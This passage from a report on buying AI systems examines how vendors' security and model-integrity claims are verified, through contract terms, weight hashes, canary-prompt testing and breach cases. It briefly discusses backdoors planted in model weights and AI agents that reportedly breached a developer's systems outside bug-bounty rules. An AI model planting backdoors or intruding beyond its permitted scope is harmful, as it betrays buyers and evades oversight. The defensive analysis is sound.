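- Before replacing or retiring a model, the contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to give the agency access to the successor while the old model is still running. The overlap is at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
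- The agency may run its own automated tests on the system as its staff actually use it.
- The contractor must report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, and must collect attestations from subcontractors.
- The agency may suspend use at any time. If it terminates the contract for cause, the contractor's liability for decommissioning costs stops at 25% of the order's value. On a $400,000 order, that would be $100,000.

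The right to test the live system is the most valuable of these, because a vendor can't satisfy it with a demonstration. The reporting duty is weaker because it applies only to changes that the contractor has identified as harmful, so it doesn't cover a switch to a smaller model that the contractor thinks is just as good. For AI agents, contractors must also summarise which model the system routed each task to, but only to the extent that the system records this. A contractor could meet every duty on the list without giving the agency a hash of the model.

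GSA narrowed the clause between drafts. The March version made a contractor responsible for every AI provider in its supply chain, including companies it had no contract with, according to *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026). The June version divided providers into four roles with different duties. Pullin and colleagues noted that some providers might not know they were supporting a federal contract. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called the duties for developers of open-weight models unworkable. The adopted clause passes duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. NVIDIA had lobbied for this, arguing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

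Assigning duties according to who handles the data makes sense for keeping data secret, but it doesn't work for integrity. A developer that releases open weights never sees the agency's data, yet it could have trained a backdoor into the model. The company with the most control over the model's behaviour may therefore have no duties.

GSA also had trouble with vague wording. Its drafts required models to follow "unbiased AI principles", a phrase from a presidential order. The adopted clause mostly drops the phrase, but the government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". According to Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that this "could mean very different things to different people". A vendor can't know in advance whether its model will pass such a test.

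### Rewriting a vague clause

The attestation "The vendor maintains industry-standard model security" would be hard to prove false. "Model security" could mean only protection from theft, and Banerjee and Aarne know of no established framework for keeping weights intact that "industry-standard" could refer to. A vendor could send a fifth of the buyer's requests to a cheaper model and still claim, by citing its firewalls, that it had kept its promise.

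A testable replacement for a hosted model might read:

1. The vendor will answer the buyer's requests only with the model in Schedule A. The schedule gives its version name and serving settings, and the hashes of its weights, tokenizer, adapters, system prompt and safety filters.
2. Whenever a server loads any of these files, the vendor will compare its hash with Schedule A. The server will not answer requests if a hash differs.
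3. The vendor will record every comparison in an append-only log. It will give the buyer the entries, with inclusion proofs, within five working days of the end of each quarter.
4. With the log entries, the vendor's chief information security officer will sign a statement that the vendor complied with paragraphs 1 and 2 throughout the quarter, or that lists every exception.
5. The vendor will give 30 days' notice before changing anything in Schedule A, and will give the buyer access to both versions during that time. In an emergency it may change a system prompt or safety filter immediately and give notice within 24 hours.
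6. The vendor will tell the buyer within 72 hours of learning that someone changed the model without authority, or that a signed statement was wrong.
7. The vendor will impose the same duties on every company that can load or change the model, and is liable for their failures.
8. The buyer may run its own tests on the live service at any time without warning.
9. If the vendor breaches paragraph 1 or 2, or signs a false statement, the buyer may suspend payment and end the contract without charge. The vendor will refund the fees for the affected period and pay the reasonable cost of repeating tests and reviewing affected work. The contract's limit on liability does not apply.

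The buyer's lawyers would need to adapt this to local law. The facts would be much easier to settle than under the original sentence, because a single log entry with the wrong hash would prove a breach.

Paragraph 4 allows exceptions because an executive who can sign only a perfect record is tempted to overlook a small failure that the buyer would rather hear about. Similarly, without the emergency rule in paragraph 5, a vendor would have to either leave its customers exposed to a newly discovered attack for 30 days or break the contract.

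The vendor still computes the hashes itself, so a dishonest one could log the right hash and run a different model. If the vendor has suitable hardware, the buyer should add a tenth paragraph requiring each server, before it receives any requests, to supply a hardware attestation whose measurement includes the weights' root hash.

### A hospital with two models

Suppose a hospital uses one model to draft discharge letters and another to assign billing codes. The developer of the first model runs it and sells access over the internet. The second is an open-weight model that a software firm quantised and installed on the hospital's servers.

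| | Hosted model for letters | Open-weight model for billing codes |
|---|---|---|
| What the hospital can demand | The nine paragraphs above, a hardware attestation if the vendor can produce one, and the auditor's tests of signature checks | The developer's original signed release, the firm's signed record of each change, and an AI bill of materials |
| What it can check itself | The hardware attestation, the log proofs, changes in the answers, and text added to its requests | The developer's signature, the hash of every file at each load, and the quantisation, by repeating it |
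| What it must accept on trust | That the approved hash belongs to the model it was promised and, without a hardware attestation, that this model is the one answering | That the firm's record of any fine-tuning is true |
| What it must accept on trust in both cases | That nobody poisoned the training data or planted a backdoor | The same |

For the open-weight model, the hospital should ask the firm for the original files, the quantised copy, and the tool and settings used to make that copy, so that the hospital can repeat the quantisation. If the hash of its result differs from the hash of the firm's copy, the firm has to explain why. The hospital has to rely on the firm's record of any fine-tuning.

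The hospital has no negotiated contract with the open-weight model's developer, and open licences usually disclaim all warranties, so only the software firm owes the hospital anything. The firm can promise that it started from the developer's genuine files and changed only the precision, but it can't honestly promise that the developer's training data was clean, because it has no way of knowing. If the hospital insisted on that promise, the firm would either refuse or sign a meaningless statement.

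With the hosted model, the hospital has a strong contract but little to inspect. Suppose it saved 300 questions at approval and asks them again every month. Clinicians normally judge about 285 of the answers acceptable, but one month they accept only 262. If each question had a 95% chance of an acceptable answer, the standard deviation would be √(300 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 3.8 answers, so a fall of 23 is very unlikely to be chance.

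The score doesn't show what caused the fall. The hospital could only complain under the old sentence, but the new clause lets it ask for that month's log entries, and an executive has to sign a statement that nothing changed or list what did. If the entries show no change but the answers stay bad, the hospital can stop using the service, though it would still find it hard to prove that anyone had lied.

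### Refusing to run a model without evidence

A requirement is easiest to enforce if the hospital's software applies it automatically. Earlier sections described a gate that checks models before they enter an organisation's systems. The hospital also needs a check each time it uses a model, because a file can change and a vendor's statement can expire after approval. On the hospital's own servers, it could work like this:

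1. The approval team signs a short record with the model's root hash, the signer it expects and the date when the approval runs out.
2. When a server starts, its loading program checks the team's signature and the developer's or firm's signature, then hashes every file.
3. If a signature is missing, the approval has expired or a hash differs, the program stops before it loads the weights and logs the reason.
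4. The server loads the previous approved version instead, from a copy the hospital has kept.

For the hosted model, the hospital can send all requests through a gateway, a program it runs between its staff and the vendor. If the vendor offers hardware attestation, the gateway sends patient data only after the attestation passes verification. Otherwise, the gateway can check only that the service reports an approved version name and that the latest quarterly statement has arrived. The vendor supplies both, so these checks won't detect false information, but the gateway will at least cut off a vendor that stops supplying statements.

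Switching a model off can do harm too. Doctors can write their own discharge letters for a day, but a hospital that relies on a model to spot strokes on scans could harm patients by switching it off suddenly. The hospital should decide in advance which tools stop and which switch to a fallback. It can keep an old open-weight model for years, but a vendor can retire an old hosted one, so the fallback for letters might have to be another vendor's model or a member of staff.

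Emergencies also require an override. Two named people could sign it, and it could expire automatically after 24 hours, because an override with no end date would soon become the normal way to run the model.

### What makes a false statement costly

Under the US False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes false statements about security to get federal money can owe up to three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A contractor that bills the government while knowing that it doesn't meet the contract's security terms may be making a false claim, according to Nixon Peabody's *Honeywell settlement shows FCA risk for NIST 800-171 gaps* (2026). SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny* adds that liability can arise even if no attacker got in. Private citizens can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, which gives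 employees a reason to report false statements.

In July 2025 Illumina, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle a False Claims Act case. According to the Department of Justice's *Illumina Inc. to Pay $9.8M to Resolve False Claims Act Allegations*, the government alleged that Illumina sold agencies machines with vulnerable software between 2016 and 2023 and falsely represented that the software met ISO and NIST standards. Erica Lenore, a former Illumina director, had brought the lawsuit and received $1.9 million, about 19% of the total. The law firm White & Case's *DOJ Secures First of Its Kind Cybersecurity False Claims Act Settlement* treats the case as new because it concerned the software in a medical device.

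Investors can also be liable. Aero Turbine, a defence contractor, and its private equity backer, Gallant Capital Partners, together agreed to pay $1.75 million over security failures in an Air Force contract. According to the Department of Justice's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*, both companies received credit for cooperating.

The LOGZONE case is the most useful for anyone drafting a requirement. Many US defence contracts require suppliers to score themselves against a list of 110 security controls, on a scale from −203 to 110. LOGZONE, which provides logistics services to the Navy, gave itself 110, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). Government assessors then gave it −170. The company agreed in June 2026 to pay $507,144, according to the Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees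 to Pay $507,144 to Resolve False Claims Act*. Outsiders could repeat the assessment and show the 280-point gap because LOGZONE had made a numerical claim about a fixed list rather than a promise of "industry-standard" security.

In the latest of these cases, Honeywell Aerospace agreed in August 2026 to pay $2,042,518.80 over two of its networks. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) classes $972,628 of this as restitution, so the total is exactly 2.1 times the restitution. The whistleblower filed the lawsuit in March 2022, almost four and a half years before the settlement. Honeywell Aerospace did not admit liability, and the government described its claims against Illumina and LOGZONE as allegations only.

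None of these cases involved an AI model, but a vendor that signed a false statement about its weights and then billed an agency for the service could face the same kind of claim. It is less clear how much the law deters large companies. Two million dollars is a small sum for a major aerospace supplier, and the alleged failures lasted for nearly four years.

In July, the Defense Department also indefinitely suspended a plan to require suppliers handling sensitive defence information to be certified by an outside assessor from November 2026. The requirement would have affected more than 100,000 businesses, and the department suspended it to reduce the burden on smaller companies. The security duties remain in force, as Nixon Peabody stresses, but LOGZONE's score is a reason to be wary of self-assessment alone.

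### What private buyers can use instead

A private hospital can't use the False Claims Act against a vendor that deceives it, so it has to rely mainly on the contract. The contract should include the vendor's signed statements as warranties, because many contracts contain a term that cancels anything the vendor said beforehand, which could include every answer on a security questionnaire. The hospital should also make its terms override the vendor's online terms, as GSA's clause does. Otherwise, the vendor might weaken its promises by updating a web page.

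A refund alone is a weak deterrent. Suppose the hospital pays $20,000 a month, and the vendor secretly sends a fifth of the requests to a model that sells for a tenth of the price. The hospital overpays by $20,000 × 0.2 × 0.9 = $3,600 a month, or $43,200 a year. If the hospital has a one in four chance of catching the vendor and recovering the year's overcharge, the vendor expects to repay $10,800 and keep $32,400. If the vendor had to repay three times the overcharge, it would still expect to gain $10,800, and it would break even only at four times.

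The contract can make the vendor pay for the real consequences. If clinicians had to review 2,000 discharge letters at $30 each, that alone would cost $60,000. The contract can't simply impose a large fine, because US and English courts may refuse to enforce a sum meant as punishment. Many vendors limit their total liability to a year's fees or less, so paragraph 9 removes the limit. Losing the hospital's business would probably worry the vendor more than any of these payments.

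Better detection also lowers the repayment needed to deter overcharging. If the hospital had a three-in-four chance of catching the vendor, making the vendor repay one and a third times the overcharge would be enough to remove the expected profit. Money spent on hardware attestation or regular tests may therefore do more good than a long negotiation over damages.

A private buyer, such as a hospital, also lacks the help of whistleblowers. An engineer who knows that a vendor's statement is false earns no reward for telling the hospital and may lose their job. The hospital can require the vendor to give its staff a way to report false statements and to promise not to punish anyone who uses it, but would have difficulty enforcing these terms from outside the company.

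### Leverage, secrecy and cost

A small clinic probably couldn't get a large AI company to accept the nine paragraphs. Zava recommends copying the structure of GSA's clause "without assuming GSA's bargaining power", and even GSA had to settle for "reasonable efforts" in places. This is a serious problem for hosted models. The clinic can join a purchasing group or choose a vendor that already offers hardware attestation to everyone. If it can get only a few terms, it should ask for the exact version, notice of changes and the right to leave without charge, since these put little burden on an honest vendor. An open-weight model needs much less bargaining, because anyone can verify a signature that the developer has already published.

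Vendors also have secrets to protect, but a hash of the weights doesn't reveal the weights, so secrecy is a poor reason to withhold it. They have a better case for withholding a detailed description of their security controls, which could help an intruder. An independent auditor can read that description and report the findings to customers, who then have to trust the auditor. Notice of changes can also reveal a vendor's release plans, but a duty of confidentiality should deal with that.

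Buyers most often underestimate the time it takes to read the evidence. A hospital that uses 30 AI products and spends four hours a quarter reading the evidence for each would spend 480 hours a year, about a quarter of one person's working time. If nobody reads the evidence, the vendor learns that any document will do. The hospital should therefore ask first for evidence that software can check, such as signatures, hashes and hardware attestations, and have staff read evidence only for the few products that could hurt patients.

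## How have vendor attestations failed?

Vendor attestations have failed because they were false, because they were true but covered something else, because events overtook them, because they stopped at a subcontractor, or because nobody checked them. Cases from 2026 give an example of each:

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| The statement was false | The inference provider Fireworks promised Notion, which makes workplace software, that it would keep no data. According to Notion, it kept some, and intruders got hold of chat transcripts. |
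| It covered something else | LiteLLM, a software package for calling AI models, had security certificates when two malicious releases of it appeared. Such certificates cover a company's routines, not the code in each release. |
| Events overtook it | On 2 November, a theft at Fireworks seemed to involve only Notion's test data. Four days later, Fireworks warned that it might include customers' data. |
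| It stopped at a subcontractor | A routing service quietly passed some requests to an open marketplace, where sellers could log them. |
| Nobody checked it | OpenRouter listed models from the Chinese developer MiniMax as eligible for zero data retention. Outside researchers found that someone or something was opening links from the prompts days later. |

Most of these cases concern customers' data, not the model's weights. But a promise to delete prompts and a promise to run the right model both describe events on a server the buyer can't see, so they can fail in the same ways. Leaked data is also easier to detect, because a thief who uses a stolen password leaves a trace.

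### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software meant to help companies pass security audits quickly. A client works through a list of tasks on Delve's platform, and an outside audit firm then examines the evidence and issues a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. In March 2026 an anonymous client, deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the company of faking much of this process. The main allegations are these:

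- The platform supplied ready-made evidence of events that never happened, including minutes of board meetings. Clients only had to click to accept it.
- Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions in advance, and the audit firms approved them without a real examination.
- Clients received nearly identical reports, whatever their business.
- Delve hosted public "trust pages" that listed security measures its clients had never taken.

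The second allegation is the most damaging, because readers rely on an audit report being independent. If Delve wrote the conclusions, its clients' customers were reading Delve's assessment of its own work.

Readers can inspect some of the evidence. A publicly accessible spreadsheet had exposed clients' audit reports in December 2025, and deepdelver published links to the leaked files so that others could compare them. The rest comes from the experience of the accuser and other unnamed clients. For instance, the trust page was complete before the accuser's company had done any security work. The page listed a penetration test, in which hired experts try to break in, but the company had only run an automated scan.

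Delve's price should have been a warning. It first asked $15,000 for a SOC 2 audit, then lowered the price to $6,000 and added an ISO 27001 audit and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if both audits had cost nothing, $6,000 would have covered the test at only $30 an hour.

If the account is true, Delve made false documents easy to produce, and the accuser's company was also at fault for using them. The company adopted Delve's standard security policies knowing they were inaccurate, because correcting them would have taken a week. It then won business with the help of a trust page it knew was wrong.

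According to deepdelver, who is not a neutral source on Delve, the company denied the allegations when clients asked about them and blamed jealous competitors. As of early December 2026, no court, regulator or accountants' body appears to have published a finding on whether the allegations are true.

Delve had also told the accuser's company that none of its clients had ever failed an audit. Such software is meant to fix problems before the auditor arrives, so a high pass rate isn't necessarily suspicious. But if an auditor passes everyone, a pass doesn't help the reader judge a supplier's security. Suppose 70 of every 100 suppliers have adequate security. A competent auditor might pass 95% of those and 20% of the others, giving 66.5 deserved passes and 6 undeserved ones. A supplier that passes then has a 92% chance of being adequate. If the auditor passes all 100, the chance remains 70%.

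### LiteLLM

LiteLLM lets a program call models from many developers through one interface. Companies often run it as a gateway that holds their passwords for each model service and handles every prompt. Malicious code in the gateway could therefore read the prompts, rewrite them or send them to a different model.

LiteLLM held certificates obtained through Delve when two malicious releases of its software appeared in March 2026, the same month as the allegations of fake audits. Even a certificate from a strict auditor might not have prevented the attack.

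Vendor attestations can fail partly because they go out of date. A SOC 2 audit covers the previous several months, but an attacker can publish a release in minutes. A company could pass its audit in February and lose control of its release process in March without anyone having made a false statement.

Attestations can also fail because an attacker can bypass procedures that staff follow perfectly. Suppose an auditor correctly confirms that two engineers approve every code change. An attacker who steals the credential used to publish releases can still upload a different file without touching the approved code. Signed records of origin might not help either, as the Ultralytics attack showed.

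A good auditor could still have lowered the risk, for example by asking who could publish a release and whether the credential expired. The attack doesn't show that audits are useless or that Delve's were fake.

LiteLLM's users could defend themselves more directly by recording the hash of the version they had tested and installing only that version. A new release then couldn't reach their servers until someone approved it. As with a model, this doesn't help a company whose first download was the malicious version.

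### Two million decoys

Customers rarely find out whether a provider really deletes their prompts. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, tested this on a large scale for the security company Dragos. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026) describes the method:

1. Dragos put a unique web link and unique decoy credentials into each prompt. The credentials included working keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts.
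2. It sent about two million of these prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. Some carried a request for zero data retention.
3. It recorded every attempt to open a link or use a key.
4. It matched each attempt to the prompt, the model, the routing service and the privacy setting.

Each key had been in only one prompt, so anyone who used it must have had access to that prompt's contents. An opened link is weaker evidence, because security software often opens links automatically to check for malicious pages. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that large US providers also opened some of the links after a request.

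Dragos also tried to find out which companies handled each request. It included the address of an image on its own server, so any system that fetched the image revealed its location. It sent slightly malformed requests too, because each company along the way tends to wrap the next one's error message in its own, and the resulting message can reveal the route. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes with these methods, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify. A contract that binds every subcontractor is hard to enforce if the vendor can't name them all.

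The method misses thieves who read a prompt and never use what they find. It can also miss a brief theft if the buyer sends few decoys. If a thief copies everything for three hours in a 30-day month, a buyer who sends one decoy a day at a random time has only about a 12% chance of having one copied. With a decoy every hour, about three would be copied. A month with no detected theft is therefore weak evidence that a provider is secure, unless the buyer sends decoys often.

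### Attackers inside three providers

Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that Dragos found attackers had stolen prompts from three hosting providers. The earliest theft was in mid-July, and none of the providers knew about the thefts until Dragos told them. Because the providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, Dragos is almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

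In the largest breach, the attackers took every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The requests contained about 200 Amazon keys. The attackers tried some within hours, searched the empty accounts for more credentials and tried to create users so they could get back in later. One attacker seems to have been inside two providers, because keys sent to each turned up on the same rented server.

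Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attacker copied requests as they entered the provider's system. If so, a promise to delete requests after processing would not have helped, because the attacker would already have had copies.

However, the stolen requests marked for zero data retention came from the other two breaches. Attackers there may also have copied requests as they arrived, in which case the providers could have lost the data without breaking their promise. Or the providers may have stored requests they had promised to delete. Dragos's published findings don't show which happened.

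An attacker who can copy incoming requests may also be able to change them or the answers sent back. Dragos reported only theft, but its test wasn't designed to detect altered answers. A buyer could not rule out such tampering by asking for the hash of the weights, because the hash would be correct even if requests or answers had been changed.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On an open marketplace for AI services, sellers offered models at the lowest price, logged the requests and tried out what they found in them. A person on a home internet connection in France typed two of the decoy passwords into a Dragos server by hand. Some of the traffic had reached the marketplace through a routing service that hadn't disclosed the connection. Its operator told Dragos that this had stopped.

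Calculating a failure rate from the three breaches would require knowing how many providers Dragos tested and how many prompts each received. Dragos also sells security products and benefits from alarming results. But several providers have published notices about their own incidents, so the finding that prompts leaked doesn't depend only on Dragos.

### MiniMax and the stored links

Dragos reported that the systems of a Chinese AI developer, which it did not name, opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to the developer's models. They opened links from about two-thirds of the prompts marked for zero data retention or no data collection, so the setting evidently gave no protection. Dragos has since identified MiniMax as the company that exposed data from users who had opted out of storage, according to a Reuters report relayed in The News International's *MiniMax data exposure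 warning* (2026).

According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, MiniMax explained on 24 November that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, logged the links and automatically opened some of them. It had done this even to requests marked for zero data retention. MiniMax said it had deleted the links and switched the system off on the routes it had confirmed. In the requests it checked, it found no sign that prompts or answers had otherwise reached third parties.

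Even on this account, MiniMax broke the promise, because it stored part of each affected request. That part, the link, can be the most sensitive, since many private documents are open to anyone who has the link. OpenRouter told customers that test links had been triggered 40 to 130 hours after the prompts, according to a Korean news report by 송 (2026), *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*. This delay also suggests that the links were stored.

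How much more MiniMax stored is in dispute. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent a prompt containing a secret link, someone posted the link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and people in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link. KBY Technologies concludes that whoever posted the link was reading a stored copy of the full prompt.

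That doesn't follow if the provider was MiniMax, because a log of links would also have contained the whole link. Employees looking into Dragos's complaint could have searched the log for those eight characters and shared the result with colleagues. This would explain the chat fairly innocently, but the link would still have been on file more than three weeks after the provider should have deleted it.

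The promise of zero data retention most likely failed because the people who made it weren't thinking about the security log. An executive could have signed it in good faith. Attestations about data or the model should therefore list the systems they cover, including monitoring, backups and error reports.

Some customers had never dealt with MiniMax directly. Dragos found that links were opened in the same way when prompts containing them were sent to US hosts that resell MiniMax's models. Customers might assume that such a host runs the model itself. If it forwards requests to another company instead, its statements about deletion and about which weights are running cover only the host. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advised customers who had used three of the models to treat any passwords or keys they had sent as exposed.

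### Fireworks and Notion

Fireworks runs open-weight models for other companies, including Notion. Notion used Fireworks to serve models inside its product and to classify chats for a feature that shows companies how their staff use AI.

Intruders breached the AI company Fireworks twice in October 2026. In the first breach, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October, they took billing information and credentials from what the company called a "limited number of customer accounts", according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. In the second, they attacked a cloud company that hosted Fireworks' development machines and reached those machines on 24 October. Cornelißen (2026), in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*, adds that they obtained some customers' datasets and incomplete sets of model weights.

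The second break-in shows how long a chain of suppliers can be. A person typing into Notion had an agreement with Notion, which had one with Fireworks, which rented machines from the cloud company. An audit of Notion might have found nothing wrong. The theft of weights that Fireworks reported also deserves more attention than it got. Fireworks has not reported changes to any model, but intruders who can copy a customer's fine-tuned model may be able to replace it too. Affected customers should therefore compare the hash of the model in use with their own record.

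According to Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026), the news then came in stages:

| Date in November | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 | Fireworks reports a theft. The data appears to be Notion's artificial test data. |
| 3 | Notion disconnects from Fireworks. |
| 4 | Notion deletes all its data there. |
| 6 | Fireworks warns that the intruders may have reached customers' data. |
| 8 | Fireworks confirms which data they reached. |
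| 9 | Notion contacts the affected customers. |

The data included chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most of the transcripts had no label showing who wrote them, but the writers could still be identifiable from the names and projects mentioned in the chats.

Notion did well to disconnect from Fireworks on 3 November, when the evidence still suggested that no customer was affected. A company that relied on the first report would have kept sending chats to Fireworks for at least three more days. Incident reports go out of date much faster than certificates, so a contract should require the vendor to correct them as well as send them.

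Fireworks had promised in its contract to keep no data. Notion wrote on its help page, which Cornelißen quotes, that "we learned that data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". Notion learned this through the investigation, so without the break-in it might still believe the promise.

Intruders deceived Fireworks, and Fireworks also broke its word to Notion. These are separate failures that need different remedies, and the other cases can be divided in the same way:

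| Case | Did intruders get in? | Did the provider break a promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Three providers in Dragos's test | Yes | Unclear |
| Sellers on the marketplace | No | Only if they had promised not to log requests |
| MiniMax | MiniMax reported no sign of it | Yes, for the links |
| Fireworks | Yes | Yes, according to Notion |

Better security would have helped in the cases with intruders, but when the provider broke a promise, the buyer needed a way to find out. The two problems overlap, because an intruder can't steal data that the provider has actually deleted.

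### OpenRouter's response

Besides removing three providers from its platform, OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had withdrawn zero-data-retention eligibility from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's service for one model). It also notified customers who might have been affected. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named its three providers, so the two groups may not be the same.

OpenRouter withdrew eligibility from some of the 125 endpoints only as a precaution, so the total may include endpoints that broke no promise. The findings did not show a break-in at OpenRouter itself. Its customers had relied on a label whose accuracy depended on what happened at other companies.

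Besides removing providers, OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to run such tests continually. It is also checking for providers that forward requests to someone else, and demanding evidence before it restores an endpoint's eligibility. This is better than taking a provider's word, but providers now know to expect decoys, and one that wanted to cheat could learn to avoid opening links or using keys.

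OpenRouter links to notices that Novita, Phala and Together published about their own incidents. Phala's notice covers the case described earlier. Together's concerns prompts leaked from requests in June and July. Together's endpoints had all passed the two-sample test in 2024, but a provider that runs the right weights can still leak customer data.

Some customers may also have misunderstood their own settings. Turning off training in an OpenRouter account excludes providers that train on prompts, but not those that store them. To exclude providers that store prompts, customers have to change a separate setting, which allows data collection by default, or ask for zero data retention in the request. A provider that stored prompts for a customer who had only turned off training may not have broken any promise.

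### Do buyers read the reports?

Figures seem scarce on how often buyers read a supplier's audit report to the end or check a model's signature. Even a large survey would be hard to trust, because security staff know which answer they ought to give.

If the leaked Delve reports really were nearly identical, many buyers must have received them without complaining. This is only weak evidence that the buyers hadn't read them, since each buyer would normally see one report, and a copied report can look sensible on its own. The similarity became obvious once the reports were side by side. Unlike a single hospital or insurer, a purchasing group or public registry could make that comparison routinely.

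The accuser's claim that the trust page helped close deals is more direct, because one question about the penetration test would have exposed the page. But this is one anonymous company's account, and nobody knows how many of its customers asked about the test.

Better evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Suppliers often share reports through a website that can record whether a buyer opened the file and for how long. A supplier could also count how many buyers ask about a failed test listed in the auditor's report. If 200 buyers receive the report and three ask about the failure, most of the others either didn't read that page or didn't mind the failure. For models, a hub could publish how many downloads of a signed model include its signature file. That would set an upper limit on the number of buyers who checked the signature, since some would download the file and never use it.

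### A floor and someone to blame

Defenders of attestations can accept all these failures and still argue that buyers are better off with them than without. One argument is that attestations set a minimum standard. To get a certificate, a company has to consider who can log in, what happens when an employee leaves and whether anyone keeps a backup. Many companies would otherwise put this off for years.

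The Delve allegations support this a little. Even in the process that deepdelver describes as fake, each employee spent about two hours on tasks such as securing a laptop, having a background check and watching security training. Some of that was probably worthwhile. But a few of the laptops had no disk encryption, and Delve approved the company's compliance with US health-privacy law anyway. A flawed minimum standard can be worse than none if buyers rely on it and stop checking vendors' security themselves.

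The second argument, which seems stronger, is that an attestation identifies who is responsible when something goes wrong. Because Fireworks had made its promise in the contract, Notion could say exactly which term Fireworks had broken. Without the promise, Fireworks could have replied that storing data was normal practice.

Blame comes only after the damage is done, though, and can't undo the theft of a chat. It may also fall on the wrong company. A small firm that bought a certificate in good faith could have to answer to its customers for an audit that never took place, with little chance of recovering its losses from an auditor abroad. Nobody can be blamed, either, until someone discovers the problem. Notion learned of the stored data because of a break-in, the three providers in Dragos's test learned of their intruders from a stranger, and Delve's clients learned of the allegations from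 an email after a leak.

Attestations would deter more false statements if discovering them depended less on luck. Dragos recommends that buyers add decoys to their own prompts, which costs very little. A stolen decoy key identifies which prompt leaked. The nearest equivalent for the model itself is an unannounced test on the live service, which is less precise.

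## Who checks what frontier developers say about their own security?

The companies that train the most capable AI models, often called frontier developers, mostly check their own security claims. Anthropic let outside evaluators into its offices in October 2026, and OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November. But these evaluators mainly study how the models behave, and no US state will require an independent audit of a developer before 2028.

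Buyers who check everything they can still depend on a developer's claims about its own security, because only that security can prevent or reveal changes made to a model before the developer approved it.

### What developers have claimed

The developers' best-known commitments are mainly about theft. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (May 2025), Anthropic announced more than 100 security controls for a new model. These included requiring two people to approve access to the weights and limiting how fast data could leave Anthropic's network, which would slow the theft of a very large file. The limit on outgoing data does not stop an intruder from altering the weights where they are stored.

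Anthropic aimed these controls at criminals and other non-state attackers. Its policy at the time excluded "sophisticated insiders", roughly staff with lasting access to the systems that handle the weights, who are also best placed to replace the weights.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) lists regular third-party audits among its security controls, but lets OpenAI decide how much of the results to publish. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) recommends security "generally aligned with" levels defined by RAND, the research institute. It recommends level 2 for some dangerous abilities and level 4 for a model that could fully automate a team of AI researchers. A claim to be "generally aligned" would be hard to disprove, so it would be of little use to a buyer in a contract.

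RAND's five levels come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues. Each level describes the strongest attack that a developer could probably stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
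| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable states, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND's security levels measure protection from theft. Some of the required measures, such as keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them, also make tampering harder. But a developer could in principle reach level 4 without comparing the hash of the running model with an approved one. RAND doesn't certify companies, so a developer that claims a level is relying on its own assessment.

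### The Cathedral break-in

A developer can protect its weights and still have its other systems breached. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026) reports Cathedral's claim that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

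The two sides don't seem to disagree about the weights. But an assurance about weights does little to reassure a customer whose details leaked. Internal messages could also help someone attack the model later, for instance by showing who approves deployments and how those people write to each other.

Anthropic itself says that nobody reached the weights. An evaluator could test such a claim using an access log with outside witnesses, provided the log covered every route to the weights.

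### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers tampering as well as theft. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework describing how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording includes the insiders that Anthropic's policy left out. But the law sets no minimum standard, so a developer with weak protections could comply by describing them accurately.

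The duty to report incidents is narrower. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but an unauthorised change to the weights is listed as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer that found a backdoor before anyone was hurt might not have to tell the state.

SB 53 also forbids materially false statements about whether a developer follows its framework, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The framework therefore works somewhat like a vendor attestation to the public. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's revenue threshold.

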